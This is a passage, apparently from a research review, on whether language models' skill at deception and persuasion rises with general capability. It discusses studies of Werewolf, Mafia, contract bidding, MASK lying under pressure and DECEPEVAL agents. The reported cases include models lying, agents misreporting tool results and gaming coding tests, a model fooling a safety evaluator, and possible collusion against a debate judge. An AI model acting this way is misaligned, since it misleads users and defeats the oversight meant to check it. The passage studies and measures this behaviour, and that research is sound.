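Engels and colleagues also tested debates, in which two debaters argue for different answers to a question and a judge reads the transcript and decides which is correct. They rated debaters by how often the judge chose the wrong answer, and judges by how often they chose the right one.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models, the judges' ratings rose with general Elo, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

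Engels and colleagues expected the flat line because debate is adversarial. If both debaters become more capable, the one arguing for the wrong answer becomes more persuasive, but the other becomes better at exposing the mistake, and the two gains can cancel out. The flat line therefore doesn't show that more capable models are no better at arguing for a falsehood. A test of persuasive skill would have to make only one of the debaters more capable.

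The result is more informative about how to limit deception, as it suggests that a capable deceiver does less harm when an equally capable opponent argues against it in front of the same judge. The set-up assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead work together to mislead the judge.

### Werewolf among the leading models

The Mafia results came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of the best models available in February 2026 in a far larger set of games. It ran 31,472 games of Werewolf on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions.

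The eight players in each game were two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves knew each other's identities and chose a victim each night. The Seer then learned one player's role, and the Doctor protected one player from attack. By day the survivors discussed for up to two rounds and voted to expel someone.

Before the main games, the team changed the rules because the usual ones made deception too hard. The Seer could announce their role at once and the Doctor could then protect them every night, so the villagers had reliable information throughout the game. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight roles, the werewolves won about 27% of 500 games. After changes that included barring the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, the werewolves won about 43%, with the same model still playing every role. Win rates for the deceiving side are therefore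 a poor measure of a model's skill unless the rules are the same across the comparison.

For the main games, the team compared models within each role, so a model didn't gain from being a villager more often. These were the Elo ratings from the same games, with the weakest model set to 0:

| Model | Elo rating in Werewolf |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 |
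| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 |

The 151-point gap means that when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini are on opposite sides, Gemini's side should win about 70% of the time. In chess, the gap between the same two models was 800 points, which corresponds to about 99%. The gap is smaller in Werewolf partly because each player is one of eight and has teammates that may use weaker or stronger models, so even a large difference in skill has a limited effect on the result.

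This makes small studies of such games unreliable. In the full data, the models formed a consistent order, with no loops in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two such loops on average. These loops arose by chance, but a study of 1,000 games might have reported them as real.

### Do the best players make the best werewolves?

Among the models at the top and bottom of the ranking, those that played werewolf well also played the other roles well. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well both as werewolves and on the villagers' side, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. The team also estimated that replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro in any role, including werewolf, would raise that side's win rate.

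The pattern was less consistent among the mid-ranked models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse when they played the Seer, who has to share secret information without drawing suspicion. Playing an honest role with a secret is a separate skill from lying, and a model can be weak at only one of them.

A model that does well at every role in Werewolf isn't necessarily more capable in general, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with a general benchmark. They did test most of the same models at chess and poker, and the models ranked differently in those games. Grok 4 was third of ten at poker but seventh of eight at Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro led at both Werewolf and chess but lost money at poker.

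A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across the eight models that played Werewolf, it is about 0.62 between Werewolf and chess and about 0.21 between Werewolf and poker. With only eight models, neither figure is reliably different from zero. The closer match with chess is still surprising, because poker involves bluffing and chess players hide nothing. Skill at Werewolf may depend less on a general talent for deception than on following a long discussion and arguing well.

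Google's involvement is another reason to be cautious about the results. Its models came first and second, and the team tuned the rules by having one of them play against itself. Rules that balance the game for Gemini may not balance it equally well for other models.

### Separate scores for lying and catching lies

Winning at Werewolf depends on several skills at once. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces a smaller game, Mini-Mafia, to separate them. It has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then exchange two rounds of short messages and vote.

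The detective knows the truth and the mafioso has to deny it, so the remaining villager usually decides the game. Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with a formula:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at making a true accusation convincing, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between *m* and *d*. If the two speakers are equally convincing, *m* − *d* is 0 and the mafioso wins half the time. The mafioso also wins half the time if *v* is 0, because the villager is then guessing.

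To test the formula, the two researchers fitted it to some combinations of models and used it to predict the results of other combinations. Its error was about 77% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. It was least accurate when it predicted a high chance of the mafioso winning.

Under this formula, a villager with a high *v* catches the mafioso more often when the detective is more convincing, but is more likely to vote for the wrong person when the mafioso is more convincing. So *v* measures attention to the more convincing case, which helps detection only if that case is true. In these games it usually was, since mafiosos won only about 35% of the time.

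Costa and Vicente tested ten models in 14,000 games. They put each model in one role while another model played the other two, and repeated this with five different models in the other roles. The table gives the percentage of games each model's side won, averaged over the 500 games it played in each role:

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 72 |
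| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 54 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33 | 63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 56 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters won 22% of their games as mafioso, compared with about 38% for the top three. That fits the idea that deceptive skill rises with capability over a wide range, although GPT-4.1 Mini did no better than the small open models.

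Detection followed capability much less closely than deception did. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, was by far the best villager. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than the small open models, which are far cheaper. It voted correctly only 50.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, yet it was one of the best deceivers. In one game, the detective plainly accused the mafioso, the mafioso called the accusation suspiciously convenient, and Claude Sonnet 4 voted against the detective.

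Nearly every mafioso answered an accusation by accusing the detective in return, so the better ones succeeded by using the same strategy more skillfully. In 70% of its games, the worst detective, Llama 3.1 8B, never revealed its role. GPT-5 Mini, the best, revealed its role in the first round almost every time. Playing the detective well seems to depend on revealing the role early, which a one-line instruction might get weaker models to do.

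A mafioso's chance of winning depended more on which model it had to deceive than on which model played the mafioso. The ten mafiosos won an average of 9% of their games when Grok 3 Mini played both the detective and the villager, and 49% when Mistral 7B played both. That 40-point gap is twice as large as the one between the best and worst mafiosos. Speaking last also raised a mafioso's win rate by about 6 points.

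Models' deception rankings also changed with the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their 800-word prompt with a 12-word one, the new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2. Some apparent skill at deception may therefore be skill at using a particular set of instructions.

### Model games compared with human games

These ratings compare models with each other, but *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares a model's deception with people's. The researchers had GPT-4o play all ten roles in 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafiosos. Players could choose when to speak, as in a group chat. For comparison, the researchers used transcripts of 28 games between people from an earlier study.

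GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a certain day, without seeing the players' roles, and named the two players it thought were mafiosos. It named at least one correctly in 52% of readings of the GPT-4o games and 59% of readings of the human games. Random guessing would have scored 38% and 40%. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o blends in better than people and so deceives more effectively.

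The evidence for this is weak. The detector made 111 readings of the GPT-4o games and 87 of the human ones. Even if those readings were independent, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance, and they overlap heavily because the detector read the same game up to day one, then up to day two, and so on. The gap reversed on day four, though only 17 games lasted that long.

The two sets of transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to lying. GPT-4o games averaged 269 messages of about 110 words each, or about 30,000 words per game, while human games averaged 73 messages of about six words, or about 430 words per game. Kao and colleagues doubt that length made the detector less accurate, because its accuracy rose as it was given more days of a game. But a mafioso's mistakes could still be harder to detect among tens of thousands of other words, even if each extra day adds some evidence.

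Detecting deception by reading a game afterwards is also different from deciding whom to trust while playing, and no person tried to catch a GPT-4o mafioso in this experiment. It can't show whether deception improves with capability either, because the games used only one model.

### Vague answers in Among Us

If deceptive skill helped players win, those who deceived more should have won more. Milkowski and Weninger tested this in 1,100 games of Among Us, with Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, playing every role. Crewmates win by completing tasks or voting out the impostors, and impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. When someone finds a body, the survivors hold a meeting with three rounds of talk and a vote.

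The researchers had Gemini sort deceptive statements into three types: outright lies, such as an impostor's false alibi; omissions of important facts; and equivocation, meaning vague answers, such as claiming to have been near a room without really seeing what happened. Equivocation made up 91% of deceptive statements and outright lies about 2%. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of the 50 statements checked.

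Players equivocated more in games with more expulsions (a correlation of 0.56), perhaps because suspicion made them evasive. But none of the three types of deception predicted which side would win. Impostors won more often than crewmates overall, and their advantage grew when there were more of them. Talking more didn't help the crew win, but voting people out did. Milkowski and Weninger see equivocation as a form of self-defense rather than a way to win.

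They suggest that Llama prefers vague answers because of its training, since developers penalise false statements more than evasive ones. That would reflect inclination more than skill, as a model that could invent a good alibi but rarely tries would look like a poor deceiver in this game. Because every player was the same model, the study can't show how a more capable one would do. It does show that an impostor's win rate can depend mostly on the rules and player numbers, which makes wins an unreliable measure of deceptive skill.

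### Lying to win a contract

Unlike players in hidden-role games, business bidders may gain from lying without having permission to lie. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets up 50 contests for contracts. In each, a client describes a job and two bidders make offers. Each bidder has a private profile with its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the bidders say. It also plays a separate checker, which sees the profiles too and counts the false claims.

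The team tested three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and three non-reasoning models (Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp). They report that the reasoning models told denser lies but did not win more contracts, which would count against a simple link between capability and successful deception.

The published figures don't support the claim about denser lies. When bidders argued over several rounds with permission to deceive, contests between reasoning models averaged 4.1 to 4.4 false claims, and contests between the other models averaged 3.9 to 4.3. False claims appeared in 56% to 64% of the reasoning models' turns and 60% to 79% of the other models' turns. When each bidder made only one offer, the average share was 67% for both groups.

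The claim about winning is also hard to judge. Most of the multi-round contests set two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models against each other, so they can't show which group is better at winning. Only one of the seven pairings, Gemini against Qwen, mixed the groups. In the single-offer contests, no model won more than 12% of the time. The reasoning models averaged 8% and the others about 5%, a difference of one or two contracts out of 50.

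A firmer result is that permission to lie didn't help models win much. With permission, the share of GPT-5's turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%, but its win rate in the single-offer contests rose only from 6% to 8%. In multi-round contests between Kimi and Qwen, the reported win rate was 80% without any mention of deception and 66% with permission.

### Learning to deceive from experience

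Ying and colleagues then let the models learn from their results. After a session, each model reviewed what it and its opponent had said and who had won, wrote down what it had learned, and rewrote its own instructions. The team did this only once per model to isolate the effect of a single revision. They gave some models no particular guidance and told others to look for either honest strategies or deceptive ones.

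When Qwen was allowed to deceive, its win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the revision, and it made more false claims. GPT-5 reached 46%. The team reports that models without guidance also drifted towards deception. Deceptive strategies carried over to new kinds of contract, whereas honest ones often failed outside the contests where the models developed them. Overstating a track record works for almost any job, but an honest bid has to rest on real strengths that suit the particular contract.

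This large gain in competitive success came from changing only the model's instructions, so its general capability presumably stayed the same. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, a one-line prompt made the same model much more or less persuasive.

It is less certain how much of the gain came from lying. Revised instructions could also make a bid clearer, more specific or better suited to the client, which would help an honest bidder too. The client was always GPT-4o, so a model may have learned what persuades that model in particular. A human buyer could ask for references or check a claimed track record, and the false claims that won contracts from GPT-4o might then fail.

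## Do rates of lying in tests show how skilled a model is?

Many tests of deception count how often a model gives a false or misleading answer when it has some reason to. Unlike hidden-role games, they don't measure whether a lie worked, so a model that deceives in 90% of cases isn't necessarily better at deception than one that does so in 10%.

### What a rate of false answers mixes together

Suppose a model knows the relevant facts in 50% of cases and lies in 60% of those. It guesses in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong, so 30% + 25% = 55% of its answers are false. A stronger model knows the facts in 90% of cases and lies in half of those. It also guesses wrongly in half of the rest, so 45% + 5% = 50% of its answers are false. The stronger model gives fewer false answers but lies in 45% of all cases, compared with 30% for the weaker model.

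Even an accurate lie rate doesn't measure how good a model is at deceiving people. Suppose two models each talk to 100 people. One lies to all 100 and fools 10, while the other lies to only 10 and fools them all. Both mislead 10 people, but the second is far more skilled, even though its lie rate is a tenth as high.

To measure how skilled a model is at deception, researchers have to establish that it knows the truth, tell it to deceive so that reluctance doesn't affect the result, and record whether the listener ends up with a false belief. They have become good at establishing what a model knows, but their largest tests mostly let the model choose whether to deceive, and few record whether anyone believed the model.

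### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from a team at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, separates lying from error by comparing a model's own answers. The team asks the model a neutral question about a fact three times, and adds two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, the team treats them as the model's belief. The team then puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement, and checks what the model says about the same fact.

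A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers from a model that has no consistent belief. The automatic scoring matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples.

The share of lies ranged from 13% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60), meaning a smaller share of cases without a lie.

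Small models partly owe their good scores to ignorance, since a model without a stable belief has nothing to contradict. The Qwen2.5 family shows how much this matters. The last column is a calculation from the published figures and leaves out all cases in which the model evaded or had no belief:

| Parameters | Accurate beliefs | Lied | Stated its belief | Lies as a share of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
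| 0.5 billion | 21% | 15% | 16% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 47% | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 64% | 48% | 27% | 64% |
| 72 billion | 66% | 49% | 23% | 68% |

The raw rate of lying more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but it rises only from 49% to 68% among cases in which the model had a belief about the topic and took a clear position on it. That is still a real increase, but it could come from larger models being better at following instructions, since the pressure prompts often give the model a role that calls for a falsehood. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the press statement.

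In a forum post introducing the benchmark, the team said they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines. The negative correlation between scale and honesty weakened when they left out cases where the model had no belief, and disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

Results from later models cast doubt on the claim that honesty doesn't improve. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning avoided lying in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, found that honesty scores on the leaderboard correlated with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles (0.52), and on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks (0.47). The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was 0.15,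 too small to distinguish from zero.

The two analyses used different models and different proxies for capability, which may explain some of the reversal. But some of the most capable models on the leaderboard rarely lie, and it is much more likely that their developers trained them not to than that they nearly lost the ability. This suggests that the lie rate doesn't measure skill. The scores are also flawed because evasive answers count in a model's favour. Between 25% and 35% of responses on the leaderboard were evasive or came from a model without a clear belief.

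### The same task with and without a temptation

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task step by step. It gives each agent the facts it needs. In one example, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the test is whether the agent claims to have downloaded it.

The team wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. The two tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version makes only routine demands. The induced version adds one of four temptations: pressure (a missed deadline may get the agent replaced), an incentive such as a reward, an opportunity (nobody will check), or a conflict between honesty and another goal. An agent that misreads a file should misread it in both versions, so the difference in lying rates between the versions is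 a fairly clean measure of the temptation's effect.

A Claude model judged the records, and it agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100. The temptations raised the deception rate of all nine models in all three types of task. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.2% to 36.8% in tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results. Claude Opus 5 went from 20.4% to 64.4% in coding tasks, where deception includes exploiting the tests that check the code. Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6% in long tasks with many steps.

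The neutral rates are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 was counted as deceptive in 58% of the neutral long tasks. Facts change during these tasks and the agent has to correct its earlier records, so in some of these cases it may have lost track of the facts rather than concealed them. Pairing the tasks helps remove such mistakes from the increase, but not from the neutral rate.

One follow-up experiment shows that a model's deception rate can change without any change in its skill. The team gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with one temptation, then added the other three in turn. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model could deceive just as well under four temptations as under one, but it refused more often, apparently because the heavier manipulation was easier to recognise.

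### More capable models, more or less deception

Xu and colleagues also compared deception with general performance, using the closest available benchmark for each type of task from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models. Stronger models generally deceived less under temptation in tool use, but tended to deceive slightly more in coding. In the long tasks, five of the nine models had deception rates of 94% or higher, which left little room for a pattern.

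If a general skill at deception grew with capability, it should not lower the rate of lying in one type of task and raise it in another. Some of the rise in coding tasks could reflect ability, since a model has to be a fairly good programmer to find a way to cheat a test. But that trend is weak and based on nine models.

Models with similar capability also deceived at very different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on the benchmark for long tasks, but under temptation GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 47.8%. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models.

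### Staying silent about the death room

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) observed deception in a game that assigned no agent a deceptive role. Four agents, each a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth two points to an agent alone in the room, one point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 to talk and commit to a room.

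Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 runs. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of all runs, but the rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Rates also varied among models from the same developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model up from Terra in OpenAI's range, deceived in 90% of its runs. Within a family, more capable models did not deceive less often.

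These figures depend on a broad definition of deception. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares its knowledge nor uses it to help the others, so an agent can qualify by staying silent. Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room in 69% of its runs. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. The team classified only one of the 392 runs as a false statement about a room or about the agent's own knowledge. Under a definition like MASK's, almost none of this behavior would count as lying.

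The narrower definition also has a drawback. Of the 50 deception benchmarks Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested for false statements, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. A skilled deceiver might prefer misleading truths because fact-checking wouldn't catch them, and it would look honest on most of these tests.

A small change to the prompt sharply lowered the deception rates of two models. When the team told all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 kept deceiving at high rates, and Grok often denied knowing anything. The models were the same in both versions, so a difference in skill can't explain the drops.

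The game does have listeners to fool, but its results can't measure how well an agent fools them. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of the original runs. This still happened in 81% of runs where the informed agent openly named the room, partly because others doubted the warning. The rules probably contribute too. Each agent wants a room to itself, and with four agents and four rooms, the obvious plan sends someone to the death room whether or not anyone deceives the others.

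Four models took part in both studies, so their rankings can be compared. The first three columns give the rates under temptation from Xu and colleagues:

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks | Four Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.2% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% | 6% |

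Terra deceived most often in two of the four columns and least often in the other two. If these rates mainly reflected one skill, the models' ranking should be much more stable across columns.

### Telling a model to deceive

Instructing a model to deceive mostly removes the question of whether it is willing to. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to deceive another model and recorded whether the deception worked. This design comes closest to what a test of skill needs.

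In one game, a restaurant adviser talks with a tourist who wants authentic local food. The adviser knows which of two restaurants is authentic but earns a 20% commission from the other, and succeeds if the tourist books the one that pays the commission. In the other game, a model whose prompt describes it as "misaligned with human values" has to pass a safety assessment by another model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost every time when told to deceive. In the safety assessment, every model except Llama 3.3 fooled the evaluator in every round. GPT-4o did worse in some versions of the restaurant game.

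These results can't rank the models because most of the scores are at the test's maximum. Pham ran only 20 to 40 rounds of the safety assessment per model. A model with a true success rate of 95% would win all 20 rounds more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so it could easily look identical to a model that never fails. The one clear difference is Llama 3.3's lower score, and that may only mean that its target was harder to fool. Llama 3.3 tried to fool GPT-4o, while the other three models tried to fool Llama 3.3.

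Deception was also easy, because the tourist knew only what the adviser said about the two restaurants and had to pick one. Even without instructions to deceive, the models in the safety assessment chose deception over confession in every round, so the game showed no difference in their propensity to deceive either.

A better test would make the listener harder to fool until the deceiver succeeds about half the time, because differences in skill are clearest at that rate. For example, the tourist could read reviews or ask a second adviser. The choice of listener can greatly affect the results, as it did in Mini-Mafia.

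Until researchers run such tests on models of very different capability, lie rates provide only indirect evidence about skill. MASK shows that larger models more often know the truth, which they must know in order to lie, and the instructed games show that models from early 2025 could already mislead a poorly informed listener. Neither result shows that more capable models lie more convincingly. Deceivers' win rates in hidden-role games are better evidence on that question, though they depend on the rules and opponents.

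## How strongly do these skills correlate with general benchmarks?

Several of the deception studies used a single benchmark or Chatbot Arena ratings as a proxy for general capability. Researchers can get a better proxy by combining many benchmarks into one score, usually with principal component analysis.

### One score from many benchmarks

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In this invented example, the general score comes from the three benchmarks, and the persuasive effect in the last column plays no part in it:

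| Model | Maths | Science | Coding | General score | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10% | −2.3 | 4pp |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20% | −0.3 | 6pp |
| C | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 9pp |
| D | 80% | 60% | 30% | 1.8 | 8pp |

The first step is to put the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D is then 1.34 standard deviations above average in maths and science, and 0.45 above in coding.

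The next step is to find the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. These weights are the first principal component. Here they are 0.64 for maths and 0.54 for each of the others. Maths gets the largest weight because it correlates at 0.8 with both science and coding, which correlate at only 0.4 with each other. Model D's general score is

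0.64 × 1.34 + 0.54 × 1.34 + 0.54 × 0.45 ≈ 1.8

This one score captures 78% of the variation in the three benchmark columns. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would capture about a third.

Finally, the general score can be compared with any other test. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure, is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models. Models C and D swap places on persuasion, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. That sounds high, but with four models a random order would do at least this well one time in six.

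Models' scores on real benchmarks are strongly correlated with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the largest component explained 79.4% of the variation among leading models. That component contained as much variation as 9.5 separate benchmarks, while the largest component in random data rarely contains more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth.

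That comparison with random data is necessary because principal component analysis always produces a first component, even from unrelated tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the method therefore summarises a table of scores without providing a testable model of ability. A testable model would specify how ability produces scores, so data could show it to be wrong.

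A single score for general capability misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second component in benchmark scores, nicknamed "Claudiness", which describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths. Claude models often have this profile, so benchmark scores partly depend on which company built the model.

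### What "Safetywashing" found

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this method to tests of AI safety. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measured general capability, so a company could present a larger model's higher score as progress on safety. They calculated a general score from 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models and, separately, for 27 base models. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

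They then correlated the general score with each safety test, scored so that a higher number meant a safer model. As a yardstick, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the team counted anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
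| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writes replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Writes replies that people prefer | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

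QuALITY and GPQA count as safety tests because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable.

Whether calibration appears to rise with capability depends on how it is measured. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of its answers, it gets 70% of those answers right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it improves when a model knows more.

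None of the tests measured persuasion or theory of mind. Sycophancy, MACHIAVELLI and TruthfulQA come closest to deception, but none of them measures whether a model can deceive anyone. Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI measure how a model tends to behave, and TruthfulQA measures whether it repeats common misconceptions.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave don't. By that reasoning, persuasive skill should rise too, because it is an ability rather than a tendency. But they warn that such arguments predicted the correlations badly, and that the correlations can only be found by measuring them.

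The correlations also depended on which models were in the sample. IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions such as word limits, correlated with the general score at 0.58 among chat models and 0.17 among base models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, before models trained to reason at length became common.

The Mafia experiments used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability. These ratings have a correlation of 0.62 with a combined benchmark score, so they are a mediocre substitute for it.

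### Eight persuasion tests beside a general score

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie made the comparison for persuasion that was missing from the 2024 study. They ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. For the general score, they averaged each model's standardised results on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. No people took part, and GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in tests that needed one.

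One test gave unstable results, so they left it out of this analysis. These are the other eight:

| Test | The model's task | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | 0.58 |
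| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win over someone who resists a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | −0.57 |

With 15 models, a random ranking gives a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. The result for Benign Request falls just inside this range, and several others are only slightly above it.

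The negative result for False Claim comes mostly from refusals. More capable models declined the task more often, and the test scored a refusal as a failure to persuade. Many refusals were indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Among paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%, and the models' ranking followed general capability.

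This suggests that the skill rises with capability and that safety training hides the increase. But if a model refuses most of the claims, those it accepts may mostly be ones that are hard to recognise as false, and these may also be the easiest to make a listener believe. Comparing the models on the same claims, with no refusals, would remove this doubt.

The tests also correlated weakly with each other, at 0.25 on average. The average was 0.35 among the ten smaller models the team ran on its own computers, and 0.00 among the five leading models. Most of the tests showed that a very small model was a poor persuader, but not which of the best models was the most persuasive. This may be partly because GPT-4.1 mini was too easy to persuade, which would make strong persuaders look alike.

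### Manipulation and games

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared manipulation with Arena ratings. They gave 13 models 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone on a purchase, along with a hidden instruction stating the model's main objective. GPT-4o played the user and also scored each conversation, including the model's private reasoning, for 15 manipulation tactics.

Of the 12 models with an Arena rating, five were rated above 1420, including the four most manipulative models. The fifth was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest rating. The manipulation scores measure how much manipulation a model used, so this is better evidence about models' inclination to manipulate than about their skill at it.

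For games, the correlations are moderate at best. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) had models play eight text-based games against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-32B. Of nine general benchmarks, AlpacaEval and the knowledge test MMLU correlated most strongly with the models' win rates, both at 0.66. The games tested how well models learn from experience, so they don't isolate deception.

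On Kaggle, models' rankings depend heavily on the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested ten leading models at both chess and poker, and the rank correlation between the two games was only about 0.16. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ranked eighth at chess and fourth at poker. Neither game involves conversation, so a weak correlation between Werewolf and another game would not be evidence that deception is a separate skill.

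The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about games in which models have to cooperate or coordinate. It finds that neither larger models nor the usual ways of improving reasoning reliably lead to better strategic behaviour towards others.

### Why a high correlation proves little

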